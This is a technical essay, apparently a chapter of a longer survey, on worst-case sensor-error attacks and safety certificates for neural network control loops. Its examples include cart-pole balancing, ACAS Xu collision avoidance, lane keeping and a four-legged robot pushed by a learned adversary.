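The random test covered more than five and a half hours of simulated balancing, and the pole never tilted by much more than the reading error. The computed sequence produced six times that tilt in 50 seconds. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues applied random errors for 100 seconds, then the computed sequence for 50, then random errors again, and the large swings appeared only during the computed sequence.

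A tilt of 0.44° is small, and the pole did not fall. The tip of a one-metre pole would move by less than 8 mm. Whether this tilt counts as a failure depends on the angle limit the user sets, which is a free variable in the experiment.

The attack reached 29 standard deviations of the random test, but the linear theory gives ratios this large even when the network has no unusual fragility. In the previous section's oscillating loop, whose swings faded by 1% per step, the ratio was 22. It would be about 29 if the swings faded by 0.6% per step, enough to halve them in a little over two seconds at this sampling rate. The attack also uses only the linear part of the network. A conventional linear controller with equally light damping would probably have the same weakness, so the experiment is better evidence about lightly damped loops than about neural networks.

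### A bound that no sequence can exceed

To bound the tilt from above, Wang and colleagues have to account for the network's remainder π₀, which the attack ignored. Their algorithm treats it as an extra disturbance:

1. Take a range of possible readings, starting from zero width.
2. Use the bounding tool to find K₀ for this range, the largest value that the remainder can have within it, and the largest force that the network can return.
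3. Multiply the perturbation limit by its peak gain through the linear loop, do the same for the bound on the remainder, and add the two. This gives new bounds on the state and the readings.
4. If any bound exceeds its constraint, stop without a certificate. If the new range of readings fits inside the old one, stop with a certificate. Otherwise take the new range, widened by one part in a million, and go back to step 2. Give up after 200 rounds.

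Induction over time keeps this reasoning from being circular, even though the bound on the readings depends on a bound on the remainder, which in turn assumes a bound on the readings. The pole starts upright, so the first reading lies inside the range. If all readings up to some step have stayed inside, the remainder has also stayed within its bound, and step 3 shows that the next reading is inside too. This holds at every later step, so the certificate has no time limit. Control theorists call such a range a positively invariant set.

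The scalar plant from the previous section, x[t+1] = 1.1·x[t] + u[t] + w[t], is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose the controller applies u = −0.6·x while |x| is below 2.5, and beyond that the magnitude of u grows by only 0.2 per unit of |x|. ReLU networks produce bends of this kind. With K₀ = −0.6, the linear loop has a = 0.5 and a peak gain of 2. The remainder is zero up to |x| = 2.5 and grows in magnitude by 0.4 per unit after that.

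With a perturbation limit of 1.3, the remainder is zero in the first round and the bound on x is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. At 2.6 the remainder can be as large as 0.04, so the second bound is 2 × 1.34 = 2.68. The third is 2.74, and the sequence converges to 3.0. A constant push of 1.3 also drives the real loop towards 3.0, so the certificate is exact in this example.

### The five-fold gain over the older method

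The older method describes the remainder by a single number, its Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the range. In the scalar example, the steepest slope is 0.4. At a reading of 2.6, the method must allow for a remainder of 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04, although the true value is at most 0.04. Its bound on the state is 13 instead of 3.0. If the slope were 0.5 or more, the method would give no bound, because the remainder could feed back on itself without dying out.

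Wang and colleagues prove that their conditions hold whenever those of the Lipschitz method do, so the new certificate is never worse. On the cart and pole, with the tilt limited to 50 units (0.7°), it covers reading errors of up to 5.3 units (0.074°). The conditions of the Lipschitz method fail for reading errors above 1 unit, however large the tilt limit.

Wang and colleagues knew of no tool that gave a tight Lipschitz constant for the remainder, so they estimated the baseline's constant by sampling slopes, which can miss the steepest one. They point this out in a footnote. A correct constant could only be larger and would make the Lipschitz method look worse, so 5.3 is, if anything, too low for this network and this tilt limit. Because the constant is only an estimate, the older method did not prove that a reading error of 0.014°, the unit in this comparison, is safe.

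The factor also comes from a single trained network. According to the 2019 abstract, the method "achieves 5 times better" results than the Lipschitz one. Wang, Weng and Daniel changed this to "could achieve", which is more accurate, in the abstract of the 2020 conference version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*. Both abstracts include the same claim that the attack far outperforms Monte Carlo search.

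### Closing in on the true limit

The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case tilt, and the certificate gives an upper bound. At level 5 the attack reaches a tilt of 31.4. The certificate for level 5.3 guarantees a tilt of at most 50, which also holds at level 5 because every sequence permitted at level 5 is also permitted at level 5.3. In degrees, the worst tilt that a 0.07° reading error can cause is therefore between 0.44° and 0.70°. The largest tilt in the random test was 0.073°, so the test underestimated the worst case by a factor of 6 to 10.

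This means that a tilt limit of 0.8° is safe at this level and a limit of 0.4° is not. Whether a limit of 0.6° is safe is still unknown, but a better attack or a tighter proof could settle it.

Both the attack and the certificate contribute to the gap. The attack ignores the remainder, so some of its signs may be wrong for the real network. The certificate assumes that at every step the remainder has its largest possible size and pushes in the most harmful direction. In the real loop, the remainder's size and sign depend on the readings, and it may well push the pole back toward upright.

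Below attack level 1, the attack and both certification methods agree on the limit, probably because the readings stay within one linear piece of the ReLU network. The remainder is constant there, so the loop is effectively linear and the sign rule gives the exact worst case. The remainder starts to matter once the readings cross a bend. The Lipschitz method plausibly breaks down at about that point because its bound immediately includes the new slope in full.

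### Learned plants and rounded forces

Computing the certificate requires the equations of the plant, which are unknown for many robots. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the certification with a model fitted to data from the nonlinear simulator. They applied random forces in episodes of 30 steps, fitted the matrices A and B by least squares, and refitted them on 100 random resamples of the data. They used the largest difference between a refit and the original fit as the allowance for modelling error, which the algorithm treats as a third disturbance. With data from 100 episodes, about one minute of simulated time, the certified limits came close to those for the true linear model.

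This certificate is reliable only if the allowance covers the true error. The spread between fits measures how much the estimate depends on the particular data, and Wang and colleagues say only that the true error lies within this spread with high probability in practice. The spread also may not cover the difference between a nonlinear plant and the best linear model of it. They mention other methods that give firmer guarantees but require further technical conditions.

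They also rounded the network's output to discrete levels, as in the many reinforcement learning tasks where the controller chooses from a short list of actions. The force then jumps when a reading crosses a threshold. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and the pole may never come to rest, so methods that rely on smoothness or on a stable resting point don't apply. The new certificate needs only the range of forces the network can return, and rounding to the nearest level widens that range by at most half the gap between levels at each end.

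### Whether simulation can certify the loop

Wang and colleagues conclude that exhaustive Monte Carlo simulation cannot certify the safety of a neural control loop, and they are right if the loop faces an adversary. A tester who saw a maximum of 5.2 in a million steps and declared a tilt limit of 10 safe would have been wrong by a factor of three. More sampling wouldn't have helped much, because even with two possible errors per step, there are 2^2500 error sequences in 50 seconds.

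They also call the tester's reasoning mistaken, because the tester may conclude that a tilt above 5.2 has a probability of one in a million and then falsely call every tilt limit above 5.2 safe. The probability estimate is reasonable if the errors are independent. A normally distributed tilt with a standard deviation of 1.1 exceeds 5.2 in either direction about twice in a million steps, so the sampled maximum is about what one should expect. The tester's only mistake is applying a result about one kind of noise to all permitted errors.

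The obvious objection to the attack is that natural errors aren't computed from the loop's impulse response. This objection is very strong if the errors are independent. If the loop is also roughly linear and the errors are uniform, Hoeffding's inequality, written in terms of the tilt's standard deviation σ, limits the chance of a tilt of at least s at a given step to exp(−s²/(6σ²)). For s = 31.4 and σ = 1.1, this is less than one in 10^50. An engineer can therefore ignore the computed sequence if the only threat to the pole is independent noise at every step.

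The simulation alone supports a much weaker claim. The million steps make up 400 stretches of 50 seconds, which are nearly independent if the effect of a disturbance dies out within several seconds. No stretch exceeded 5.2, so by the 3/N rule the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.75% of such stretches would. Any stronger claim depends on the assumption that the loop stays close to linear at tilts the test never reached. That assumption failed for the limited actuator in the previous section, where a rare excursion past a threshold turned into a runaway. For the pole, the certificate makes the random test more trustworthy because it rules out a runaway at level 5, where no sequence can push the tilt past 50.

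Real sensors rarely produce independent errors, which considerably weakens the objection. Slow drift is the mildest case for this constraint, because a constant error in the angle reading leaves the pole upright. But it also displaces the cart, so drift is a serious disturbance if reaching the end of the track is a concern.

Vibration is more dangerous. If the sensor mount shakes at the loop's resonant frequency, the angle error is a sine wave, which in a lightly damped linear loop does about 79% as much harm as the most harmful square wave. For the pole, this suggests a tilt of about 25 units, or 0.35°, nearly five times the maximum in the random test. This frequency can arise without anyone choosing it, because the pole and cart shake whatever is mounted on them at the frequency of their swing.

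Other errors depend on the motion in a similar way. A 12-bit angle encoder divides a full turn into 4,096 positions, 0.088° apart, so rounding alone makes its readings wrong by up to 0.044°, or about 3 units. The rounding error is a fixed function of the pole's angle, so it repeats when the pole rocks back and forth. The certificate guarantees that the tilt stays under 0.7° for any pattern of errors below 0.074°, which avoids the laborious task of working out their distribution.

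A tester without a certificate could still improve on independent noise by trying sine-wave errors at 100 frequencies, for 50 seconds each. This would take 250,000 steps, a quarter of what the random test used. If one of the frequencies falls near the resonance, the test should come within about 20% of the computed attack. The tester wouldn't need the network's weights or the plant's equations. If there is a model of the sensor's errors, a search can also weigh error sequences by their likelihood, as in the taxiing aircraft example below.

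### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have mainly worked on making the proof less conservative. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the bounding tools that Wang, Weng and Daniel used. It takes the network, the plant and the condition to be proved as one function, so it doesn't have to treat the network's remainder as an independent worst-case disturbance. The program first runs a gradient search for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes linear bounds over the whole region, and if these are too loose, it cuts the region into smaller boxes, where linear bounds fit better. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out before every box is settled, the program returns "unknown".

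For disturbances with a size limit, the condition uses a function V that measures how far the state is from rest. The tool has to show that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

for every state in the region and every permitted w, where κ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) is never larger than a number ν. Each step then removes at least a fraction κ of V and adds at most ν. If V starts below some level ρ, and ρ is at least ν/κ, it can never rise above ρ. In the scalar loop with V = |x| and disturbances of size at most one, κ is 1 − a, ν is 1, and the bound ν/κ is the peak gain 1/(1 − a). For nonlinear loops, V can be a neural network trained for the purpose, which allows invariant sets of almost any shape in place of a box around zero.

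Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) show how much this helps in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, where a small neural controller balances a pendulum against an unwanted torque of up to 10% of the motor's maximum. They looked for a set of states in which they could guarantee that the pendulum stays and that the disturbance has a limited effect on it, and measured the set's area in the plane of angle and angular speed. An older method, which replaces each nonlinearity by quadratic bounds, certified an area of 0.16. The new tool certified 8.2 for the same controller and the same V. Training both the controller and V for the purpose raised the area to 12.5, or 78 times the original, so most of the improvement came from the better bounds.

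Their training uses both ways of testing a loop. Each round draws some states and disturbances at random and finds others by gradient search, because the regions where the condition fails can be so thin that uniform sampling misses them. After training, the gradient search found no violation up to an area of 13.1, while the tool could prove the condition up to an area of 12.5. With the original controller and V, both areas were 8.2.

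This bracket is much narrower than the one for the cart and pole, but it bounds a different quantity. The gradient search looks for a single state and disturbance that violate the condition on V. Finding them shows that this V can't prove the larger region safe, though another V might. The 31.4 for the pole came from a complete sequence that tilted it that far, so no proof can put the maximum tilt below 31.4.

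Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, study a controller that receives the true state plus an error within fixed bounds, and the plant can be nonlinear. They work backwards from the end of the run to compute, for each state, how close to failure the worst errors could bring the system. If the controller is simple enough, the computation is exact and gives both a safety certificate and the worst sequence of errors, which serves as an attack. For a neural controller, they usually have to bound the network's output over all readings that the error permits and treat every action in that range as possible. The result is still a valid proof of safety, but it is conservative and covers only a run of fixed length.

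Other work relaxes assumptions of the cart-pole study. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also bounds the plant's motion between control steps, while the controller holds its last action. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a conventional controller designed to tolerate small errors in its actions. A network that imitates this controller closely enough has the same safety guarantee, though the guarantee is probabilistic when disturbances are random.

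*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) falls between random and worst-case testing. It bounds the average of the worst outcomes under the least favourable distribution in a family. That would suit an engineer who knows roughly how large the sensor errors are but not their exact distribution. The control example is tiny, with two state variables and three hidden units, and it bounds the state only one step ahead, so it does not deal with errors that build up over time.

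Proofs also depend on how the control problem is expressed mathematically. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found conflicting results on two benchmarks, one of them a single pendulum. One tool had used a different abstraction of the problem from the rest.

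## Steering an aircraft into a collision with the smallest sensor error

Wang and colleagues fixed the size of the sensor error and bounded how far it could tilt the pole. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the failure and computed the smallest sensor error that can cause it. If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, their method gives a nearly exact answer for a given starting point, leaving almost no gap between attack and certificate.

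The main example is a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a very large lookup table, and its developers compressed it by a factor of 1,000 by training networks to imitate it. The system issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a set of 45 small networks. The system selects one based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing from the nose of the controlled aircraft, its relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. An encounter counts as a near mid-air collision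 if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

### From sensor errors to a tree of advisories

A sensor error can take infinitely many values, but it affects the flight only through the advisory, so two errors that lead to the same advisory leave the aircraft in the same place a second later. The adversary therefore in effect chooses a sequence of advisories, and the possible sequences form a tree with five branches at every node.

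Each branch has a cost e(x, a), the smallest error that makes the network issue advisory a when the true state is x. The advisory that the network would issue anyway costs nothing. Krish and colleagues express the error in each measurement as a percentage of that measurement's full range, and the largest of these percentages is the size of the error. Because the perturbation limit applies to every step separately, the limit that a whole path requires is the cost of its most expensive step:

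E(path) = max over t of e(x[t], a[t]).

The goal is the unsafe path with the smallest E.

The smallest sensor error needed for a branch is found with a network verifier called nnenum. Given a set of possible readings, nnenum determines whether any of them would produce a given advisory and, if so, returns one that would. A binary search finds the smallest error that can produce the advisory, to within 0.01% of the measurement range. Starting from the full range, this takes about 14 calls to the verifier. The attack uses the last reading nnenum returned as the false reading.

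The tree search uses these costs as follows:

1. Compute the cost of every branch at the root and put these branches on a list.
2. Take the cheapest branch on the list, wherever it is in the tree, and simulate that step.
3. If this completes an unsafe path, stop.
4. Otherwise add the new node's branches to the list with their costs, and go back to step 2.

### Why the first unsafe path is the cheapest

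Suppose the search returns a path with requirement E, and some other unsafe path needs less than E at every step. When the search took the branch of the returned path that needs E, it had not yet completed the other path, so that path's next unexplored branch was on the list with a requirement below E. The search always takes the branch with the smallest requirement, so it would have taken that one first. Hence no unsafe path has a requirement below E.

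Krish and colleagues illustrate the search with a small tree with only two advisories. The root is a collision, and the search works backward from it to a safe start. Nodes 1 and 2 require no sensor error, because the network would have issued the required advisories anyway. Every remaining branch requires some error, and the smallest is 0.4%, on the branch leading to node 3. Any remaining path between the collision and a safe start must pass through one of these branches, so this collision is impossible with errors below 0.4%.

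The search goes on to node 4, which branches off node 1, and from there to node 5. If node 5 is a safe start, the aircraft flies from node 5 through nodes 4 and 1 into the collision. The branch to node 4 was already on the list when the search selected node 3, so it requires a sensor error of at least 0.4%.

The same reasoning gives a valid result if an engineer runs out of time before the search finishes. Any unsafe path that the search hasn't found must still pass through a branch on the list, so the smallest error of any branch on the list is a lower bound on the error that path needs. The engineer can report the highest such bound reached so far as a certificate for that starting point.

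### Forward from a start, backward from a collision

The root of the search tree can be a safe starting state or a failure. In a forward search, each branch leads to the state one step later. A well-trained controller may never fail without sensor errors, so its error-free path could go on forever, and the search needs a limit on the number of steps. The search tries branches with errors only after it has exhausted the error-free branches within that limit.

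For ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues searched backward from a collision, with the controlled aircraft 500 feet from the intruder on a given heading. They calculated where the controlled aircraft must have been a second earlier under each advisory, and scored each branch by the error that would have made the network issue that advisory there. The search stops at a state where the system issues two clear-of-conflict advisories in a row, which counts as a safe start. The search needs a plant model that can run backward in time. It doesn't need a limit on the number of steps, because large enough errors can always connect the collision to a safe start.

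Backward search also has fewer states to start from, because the collision states lie on a small circle around the intruder, while an encounter can begin almost anywhere within ten nautical miles.

### How small an error is enough

The smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of the measurement range. In physical units, this is an error of up to 385 feet in distance and up to 2.3° in each of the two angles. Such a small percentage can still produce a large position error. If the intruder is 30,000 feet away, a bearing error of 2.3° shifts its apparent position sideways by about 1,200 feet, more than twice the collision radius.

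Krish and colleagues then repeated the search with errors in only some of the measurements.

| Measurements with errors | Smallest error, % of range | Physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | more than 10 | more than 6,000 ft |
| Heading only | 2.25 | 8.1° |
| Bearing only | 1.38 | 5.0° |
| Distance and heading | 2.14 | 1,300 ft, 7.7° |
| Distance and bearing | 1.30 | 790 ft, 4.7° |
| Bearing and heading | 0.85 | 3.1° each |
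| All three | 0.63 | 385 ft, 2.3° each |

The system is most sensitive to errors in the bearing measurement, while errors in distance alone have little effect. An engineer who can protect only one sensor against interference should protect the one that measures bearing.

Most of the collision paths needed errors in more than three quarters of their steps, and the largest error tended to occur near the time of the collision. An error at a single step was not enough in any of the four systems that the study tested. The feedback loop can recover from one bad reading, so the adversary has to keep introducing errors to counteract the recovery.

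Krish and colleagues did not test random sensor errors, but their results suggest that independent random errors would rarely reproduce the attack at the smallest error limit. At the step that requires the largest error, hardly any of the permitted readings produce the advisory the adversary needs. Random errors would have to produce that advisory and also the right one at most other steps. A constant bias in the bearing sensor could be a more plausible natural cause, if the errors needed along the path mostly point the same way.

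### Collisions with perfect sensors

The 0.63% margin applies only to encounters at fixed speeds that would be safe without sensor error. Bak and Tran allowed the speeds to vary and found that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a collision with no sensor error, even if the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and the intruder flies straight.

Their method also works backward from collisions. It first rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, which leaves a finite number of inputs, so the analysis only has to run the network on each one. It then divides the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and traces each piece back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory assumed for that step. If a path leads back to a starting point beyond the system's range of 60,760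 feet, the rounded system is unsafe, and Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks. On a large server, it usually took them less than a minute to find a collision that also occurs without rounding.

The baseline was random sampling, with starting conditions drawn uniformly from the operating range. It consisted of 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with changing vertical separation.

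| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million random encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the controlled aircraft in a random collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest speed in a reported collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With changing vertical separation, random sampling found a collision about once in 21 million encounters. A tester who ran a single batch would have had a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. If none occurred, the 3/N rule would let the tester say with 95% confidence that fewer than two in a million such encounters end in a collision. That bound would be correct, but it wouldn't mean the system was safe at 964 feet per second.

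At the same altitude, random sampling found collisions in about one in 88,000 encounters, but it missed a whole region of them. The collisions it found mostly involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so a tester who saw only these might have concluded that flying faster than 500 feet per second was safe.

In one of the collisions from the backward search, the controlled aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions across many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. An earlier evaluation with 1.5 million simulated encounters, which included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. That evaluation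 couldn't determine whether the noise or the system caused the near-collisions.

Bak and Tran also proved, in about 32 minutes, that the rounded system never causes a collision under their assumptions when the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers the networks only with the rounding step, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to use rounding in flight.

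### A pole, a lander and a formation flight

Krish and colleagues ran the tree search on three other systems. Two are standard reinforcement learning tasks, cart-pole and Lunar Lander. The cart-pole controller can only push left or right, rather than apply a continuous force as in the previous section. The Lunar Lander controller fires one of three engines or none. The third, Dubins Rejoin, requires an aircraft to take up a position near a lead aircraft without coming within 150 feet of it.

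| System | Actions | Smallest error, % of range | Physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.6 | 385 ft, 2.3° in each angle |
| Cart-pole | 2 | 1.6 | about 0.8° in the pole angle, with errors in the other readings |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 units of position |
| Dubins Rejoin | 16 | 7.2 | about 72 ft in relative position |

The abstract's claim of unsafe trajectories with deviations under 1% holds for only two of the four systems. The percentages are also hard to compare because they depend on how wide a range the designers assigned to each measurement.

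The Lunar Lander result probably depends as much on the starting point as on the network. A landing more than 0.5 units from the centre counts as a failure, and the most vulnerable start was at 0.45, where a tiny sensor error can be enough to push the landing past that limit. Krish and colleagues excluded from the results the many other starts that ended in a crash without any sensor error.

In the cart-pole paths, the attacks with the smallest perturbations tended to drive the cart to the right and tip the pole counter-clockwise, so the network is easier to trick into pushing right than left. A failure count from random tests would not have explained this bias.

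### How close other attacks come

An exact minimum provides a baseline for judging other attacks. Krish and colleagues took a cart-pole starting state with a minimum of 1.6% and ran three existing attacks on it, 50 times at each error limit. The strategic attack alters the readings only when the network strongly prefers one action over another. The critical point attack uses a prediction model to choose the most damaging run of consecutive steps. The third is a learned adversary, a second network trained by reinforcement learning to choose errors that reduce the controller's reward.

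| Attack | Smallest limit with any success | Smallest limit with success in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical point attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

A tester who relied on the critical point attack would have thought the controller safe against errors eight times as large as the smallest error that causes a collision. The learned adversary's best result was nearly optimal, but a tester could not have known this without knowing the exact minimum. A failed attack at 1.6% could mean either that the controller is safe at that error or that the adversary needs more training.

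The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two weaker attacks, whose designers wanted to alter as few time steps as possible rather than keep the errors small. Both typically altered about 8 steps. The tree search did at least as well by this measure too, and some of its paths needed errors in only 6 of the 15 steps.

### Where the tree search breaks down

The method requires a controller that chooses from a short list of actions. If the controller can return any turn rate, different errors lead to different states, and there is no finite tree to search. The original formation-flight controller is continuous, so Krish and colleagues trained a version with four rudder and four throttle settings, computed false readings for that version, and applied them to the original. The aircraft came close to the collision radius, but none of the trials ended in a collision. The failed trials don't certify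 the continuous controller, because the search covered only the discrete version.

Forward searches cover only short runs. The cart-pole limit of 15 steps is about 0.3 seconds at the benchmark's usual rate. Within that time the pole provably stays up if the errors are below the minimum for its starting state. A smaller error might topple it over a longer run, so the minimum for 15 steps is an upper bound on the minimum for longer runs. The certificates in the previous section, based on ranges that contain their own successors, have no such time limit.

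The guarantee also applies to only one start or one collision at a time. To find the most vulnerable collision for ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues added an outer search using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next collision to analyse. This came close to the minimum after about 110 tree searches, compared with more than 200 on average when collisions were chosen at random. But the optimiser usually found a collision that needed an error of 0.65% and missed one that needed 0.63%, which lay in a region where the required error jumps between neighbouring states. They knew about that collision from a uniform grid, and a finer grid might contain an even more vulnerable state. Krish and colleagues write that no smaller error will lead the aircraft into a collision, which is too strong a claim because they analysed only a sample of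 the possible collisions.

Finally, the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. Fifteen steps with two actions give about 33,000 sequences, and with 16 actions about 10^18. The search skips branches that need a larger sensor error than the final answer, which helps most with fragile controllers. For a robust controller, it has to work through many low-error branches that stay safe before it reaches an unsafe path, so the most robust controllers take the most computation to certify. Krish and colleagues report no run times, so it is hard to tell how far the method would scale.

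### Lane keeping and the one-step check

A verifier can avoid the tree if engineers first compute a safe set for the plant. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this for cruise control and lane keeping. It uses a control invariant set, which is a set of states from which there is always a permitted action that keeps the vehicle inside the set. The set depends on the plant and its limits, not on the network. The verifier then only has to check whether the network's action leads out of the set from any state in it. If it never does, the vehicle stays in the set forever, by the same induction as for the pole. Computing the set can take exponential time, but engineers do it separately, and checking a controller then takes minutes.

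The scalar plant from the linear section, x[t+1] = 1.1·x[t] + u[t] + w[t], shows what the check can find. Suppose the actuator can push with at most 1.5, the disturbance is at most 1, and the constraint is |x| ≤ 10. Against the worst disturbance, full force can hold the state at 5, since 1.1 × 5 − 1.5 + 1 = 5, but no higher, so the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 5, half the permitted range. A network that pushes with only 1.4 at x = 5 lets the state reach 5.1 under that disturbance. If the disturbance persists, even full force from then on can't stop the state from passing 10 about 40 steps later. In normal operation x stays near zero, where this network may be as good as any other controller.

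A group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich applies the same combination of safe sets and neural network verifiers to model predictive control, where the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of the plan. In a lane-keeping case study, the verifier found counterexamples for three neural controllers within minutes. It can find them even when a network performs as well as the baseline model predictive controller under normal conditions.

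Such counterexamples can be false alarms if the safe set assumes overly severe disturbances. A lane-keeping car can detect a bend before reaching it. The study treats this as a preview of the disturbance and computes a larger safe set, which reduced false alarms. In the scalar example, a state of 6 lies outside the safe set because a push of +1 might last forever. If the preview shows that the push will end after ten steps, full force keeps the state below 7.6 until then and brings it back afterwards, so 6 need not count as a failure.

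## Making a four-legged robot fall

A walking robot's controller usually returns target positions for a dozen joints, and each position can take any value within the joint's range, so the tree search in the previous section can't be used. Gradients are also hard to use, because the forces on the robot jump whenever a foot lands or lifts off. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. They attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg, in simulation and in the laboratory.

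The learned adversary on the cart-pole came close to the exact minimum error. Nobody knows that minimum for a walking robot, so it is harder to judge how good the adversary is.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary is a second neural network. While it trains, the robot's controller stays fixed and acts as part of the adversary's environment. Each time step of a simulated run goes as follows:

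1. The adversary receives the same measurements as the controller, including the direction of gravity, the speed of the body and the position and speed of every joint.
2. It returns a perturbation within the limits. Depending on the experiment, this is a push, an error in the orientation readings, a change to the velocity command, or a combination of these.
3. The controller acts on what it receives, and the simulator computes the robot's next state.
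4. The adversary receives a reward that depends on how close the robot is to failing.

The training algorithm, PPO, also trained the pole-balancing network. Over many runs, it adjusts the adversary's weights towards perturbations that earn more reward. The adversary doesn't need the controller's weights, but it has to observe the robot during the attack, whereas Wang and colleagues computed their error sequence for the pole before the run began.

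The reward at each step is

r = −1 + c₁·g + c₂·(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃·Σ max(0, |τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1).

The −1 applies at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary is penalised least when the robot fails early. The tilt g is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises towards 1 as it tips over. The speeds at which the body rolls and pitches are ω_x and ω_y, and the last term adds up the joint torques τ_j that exceed their limits. These three terms guide the early training. Without them, all runs of the same length in which the robot never falls would get the same score, and the adversary would have nothing to learn from.

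An adversary trained on this reward alone learned to switch each perturbation between its two extremes, much like the sign rule for linear loops. Real orientation errors don't behave like that, so Shi and colleagues smoothed the attack in two ways, and the adversary still made the robot fall. During training they penalised the product of the norms of the adversary's layers, which is an upper bound on how steeply the network's output can change with its input. Keeping this product small means that similar robot states lead to similar perturbations. In the tests on their most robust controller, they also let each perturbation change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a swing from one extreme to the other takes at least 0.4 seconds.

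### Pushes of up to 100 newtons

The first target was a simple open-source controller with no camera and no memory of earlier measurements. It had to make the robot walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The adversary could push the body horizontally with up to 100 newtons (about a fifth of the robot's weight) along each axis, but sideways in only one direction.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests with the same range of forces:

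- a constant push of random size and direction
- a random push that changes every two seconds
- a push of maximum force whose random direction changes every two seconds
- a random impact that lasts 0.2 seconds.

None of these tests produced a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 trials of one test without a fall imply a fall rate below 0.3%, but only for random pushes of that kind.

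Force alone can't explain the difference, since the third test always pushed as hard as the limits allowed. Duration can't explain it either, because a walking robot can lean against a constant push, even though that was the worst case for the slow linear loop. The robot is probably more like the oscillating loop, where the harm depends on when each push arrives. Unlike the four tests, the adversary reacts to what the robot is doing at the moment of the push. Random pushes that change several times a second would have made a stronger baseline, because some would have come at a bad moment in the stride.

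Engineers still rely on fixed tests. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) report that a four-legged robot survived 77% of a grid of disturbances with their controller and 50% with a conventional one. A fixed test this severe can rank two controllers, but the ranking applies only to the disturbances on the grid.

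Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller with joysticks for five minutes each. The volunteers could apply the same 100-newton pushes, but in any horizontal direction, and could also override the sideways and turning commands. Only three made the robot fall. In their attacks, it stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

To make the comparison fairer, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that couldn't observe the joints and could change its perturbation only five times a second. It made the robot fall in an average of 1.38 seconds, or about seven decisions. But it had practised on the simulated robot throughout its training, for far more than five minutes. The contest is therefore better evidence that the weakness is hard to find by intuition than that people are poor attackers.

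### Three degrees of orientation error

The second target was much harder. Team CERBERUS had used this controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground environments, and it rarely failed in the field. It has a memory and takes 341 inputs, 208 of which describe the height of the surrounding ground. Shi and colleagues gave the adversary three channels with the following limits:

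| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Velocity command | ±0.5 m/s forward and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
| Orientation readings | ±3° each in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 newtons |

The hardware tests left out the forces because these couldn't be reproduced accurately on a real robot. Using only the other two channels, the attack made the simulated robot fall on flat ground. The real robot lost its balance in the same way, and to protect the hardware, an automatic stop ended the run just before it fell. With the orientation errors scaled down to at most 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in the laboratory.

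The fall at 3° shows that this limit is unsafe in combination with hostile commands, but whether 2° is safe remains unknown. Shi and colleagues produced the smaller errors by scaling down the output of an adversary trained with a 3° limit. An adversary trained with a 2° limit from the start might choose a different sequence and make the robot fall.

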